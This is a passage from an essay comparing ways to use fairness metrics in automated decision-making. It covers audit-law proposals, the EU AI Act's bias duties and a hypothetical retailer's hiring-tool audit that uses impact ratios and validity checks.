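Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, describe four modest roles for computing research, none of which involves certifying a system as fair. They think these roles are useful even to people who want fundamental change. Computing research can serve as a diagnostic by measuring a social problem precisely. It can also make people define a problem explicitly, show the limits of what technology can do, or bring new attention to an old injustice, as ProPublica's work on COMPAS arguably did.

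"Against Predictive Optimization", by Angelina Wang, Narayanan and others, questions making decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do. It argues that developers should have to justify such a system, rather than critics having to prove it harmful. One problem is that a prediction may not show what would help. In an example from Narayanan's later essay, one student is likely to drop out of college because of poor grades, and another plans to leave to run a start-up. A model could correctly assign both the same risk of dropping out, but tutoring would help only the first. Narayanan also cites research showing that a welfare agency can sometimes do more good by spending money to help more people than by better predicting who needs help most.

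Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for laws that require audits, based on their search for audits in New York City. Three would make audits easier to find and compare: a central public register, a ban on overwriting old audits, and a standard machine-readable format. Four concern the analysis. Audits should cover more groups, auditors should have better access to the system, and reports should show how the tool treated people of unknown race or sex and explain how the auditor combined the data and how employers set their cutoffs. The last three would require clear guidelines for auditors' conclusions, the names of the people responsible for acting on the results, and registration of an audit before an employer uses a tool, with penalties for noncompliance.

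The ten recommendations would fix much of what went wrong in New York City, but they don't include a requirement for evidence that a tool predicts job performance. The recommendation about auditors' conclusions could also encourage people to use metrics as decision rules, since a short official verdict is easy to read as a certificate. Gerchick and colleagues say their recommendations are probably not enough to make audits effective.

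*Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) proposes a compromise between treating a metric as a signal and treating it as a decision rule. Under this proposal, nobody should deploy a system without an explicit written justification if its false positive rate for one group is more than 20% higher than for the others. The post misreports ProPublica's main figure on COMPAS, but the proposal does not depend on that figure. The post would also limit each approval to a particular use and attach conditions, such as an appeals process and quarterly audits.

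COMPAS would have needed a justification in Broward County, where the rate for Black defendants was nearly double the rate for white defendants. The medical test above, with rates of 50% and 25%, would also have needed one. The test's justification would be easy to write, because equalising the rates would hurt both groups, and a strict limit would therefore have forbidden the better policy.

| Proposal | When it applies | What has to happen |
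|---|---|---|
| Green | Someone suspects inequality in a decision | Find its causes and choose reforms before considering software |
| Wang's team | Someone plans to decide by predicting individuals' behaviour | The developer justifies predicting at all |
| Gerchick and colleagues | The law requires an audit | The employer registers a full audit before using the tool |
| ICLR Blogposts | One group's false positive rate is over 20% higher | The organisation justifies the gap in writing or does not deploy |

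An agency could adopt all four proposals, since they apply at different points. Those from Green and from Wang's team would matter most before anyone builds a system, and the other two once there is one to test.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is closer to using metrics for diagnosis than to using them as decision rules. It does not name a fairness metric or set a threshold. The Act classes software for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, it also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot find and correct bias without it. Other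 articles require human oversight and give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

Using metrics only for audit avoids the drawbacks of enforced parity, but it leaves developers to decide what counts as appropriate, and most developers of hiring tools will assess their own compliance. Regoli and colleagues, most of whom work for an Italian bank, argue that a demand for fair algorithms means almost nothing until society makes further choices, such as which groups to protect. European discrimination law settles some of those choices but also creates a difficulty, because a neutral rule that disadvantages a group may be indirect discrimination, while correcting it with a separate standard for that group may be direct discrimination.

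The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the date that now applies needs checking. Either way, there has been little chance to see how strictly authorities will enforce the duties.

### One hiring audit, worked through

Suppose a retailer uses software to choose which applicants to interview for shop and warehouse jobs. In one year it selects 250 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, so the impact ratio is 0.72. If the retailer used the four-fifths rule as a decision rule, its data scientists would have to raise the ratio to at least 0.8, whereas if it used the rule as a diagnostic, they would have to find out why the ratio is 0.72.

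They start with the data. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times. Another 60 applicants did not state their sex, and the software selected 12 of them. Even if those 12 were all women and the other 48 were all men, the ratio would still be just under 0.8, so missing data cannot explain the gap. The team then separates the two jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
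|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 125 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 0.96 |
| Warehouse | 125 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 0.48 |
| Both | 250 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.72 |

The problem is in the warehouse jobs, where the software marks applicants down for breaks in employment. These breaks are more common among the women who applied.

The retailer next checks validity by looking at 400 warehouse workers it hired before it bought the software, half of whom had a break in employment. After a year, 150 of the 200 with a break were meeting their targets, compared with 152 of the 200 without one. Breaks therefore seem almost unrelated to performance. The evidence is imperfect because managers may have hired people with breaks only if they were impressive in other ways.

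The team then looks for alternatives by scoring the same warehouse applicants without the penalty for breaks, keeping the number of interviews at 185. The software now selects 98 men and 87 women, a ratio of 0.89. The retailer drops the penalty because it does not help to find good workers, and doing so also improves the ratio. The retailer still has to check that the remaining score predicts performance. If breaks had predicted poor work, the decision would have been harder, and the retailer might have considered a paid trial or extra training. US courts ask similar questions about job-relatedness and alternatives in disparate impact cases.

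Finally, the retailer has to tell the people it has already rejected about the penalty and let them ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the result. Narayanan considers the lack of such protections a major cause of harm from automated decisions. He describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to fine print requiring a human to make every final decision. Appeals also reveal mistakes that no comparison of groups would find, such as software that misreads dates on everyone's résumé.

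Suppose the same retailer uses a different tool to score recorded interviews for call-centre jobs, and it selects 200 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 women. The ratio of selection rates is 0.95, and an audit that used this ratio as a decision rule would end there. But when the retailer compares the scores of people it hired with their later work, it finds that those with high scores resolve no more customers' problems than those with low scores, so the tool may be useless despite the nearly equal selection rates.

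The retailer's purpose is to reduce 2,000 applicants to 390, and the scores make this look like selection on merit. It could check basic qualifications and then draw lots, which would be cheaper and more honest, or pay people to hold proper interviews. Narayanan argues that such tools demean candidates, who have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. He adds that employers mostly use them for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. An impact ratio calculated for one job cannot show this difference between jobs.

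### A signal that people can ignore

The retailer in this example wanted to know what was wrong. The main objection to using metrics for diagnosis is that many organisations don't want to know, and without a binding threshold they can carry on as before. ICLR Blogposts makes this complaint about audits in general, because a company can usually acknowledge a bias and keep using the system. Employers in New York City can do the same under Local Law 144. A fixed limit is crude, but an inspector can check it in an afternoon, and a company can't explain away a breach so easily.

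One reply is to make the response to a score binding, instead of the score itself. A law could say that an employer whose tool has a ratio below 0.8 must investigate, publish its findings by a deadline and stop using the tool if it can't justify the gap. A low ratio would trigger these duties without deciding whether the tool is fair. The ICLR post's written justification works in a similar way, but a justification that nobody reads will soon become boilerplate, so someone independent would need the power to reject it.

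The four-fifths rule already worked somewhat like a trigger for further scrutiny, and vendors concentrated on the ratio because a good one excused employers from validating a test. A trigger becomes a decision rule when a good score exempts people from other duties. To prevent that, the law would have to require evidence of validity and a right of appeal regardless of the ratio.

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that regulators with few staff will never manage all this, and would do better to enforce a crude rule than to leave a subtle one unenforced. This is a serious objection, since New York City did little to enforce even a simple law. It supports a fixed limit most strongly where a tool predicts nothing, because equalising the tool's results would not reduce its accuracy, but an employer has no good reason to use such a tool.

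Using metrics for diagnosis is also expensive. Calculating a ratio takes minutes, while the retailer's investigation needed personnel records, a second run of the software and people to hear appeals. Narayanan says he has seen few attempts to measure what human involvement in automated decisions costs. If that involvement costs more than the software saves, some employers may decide they are better off without the software.
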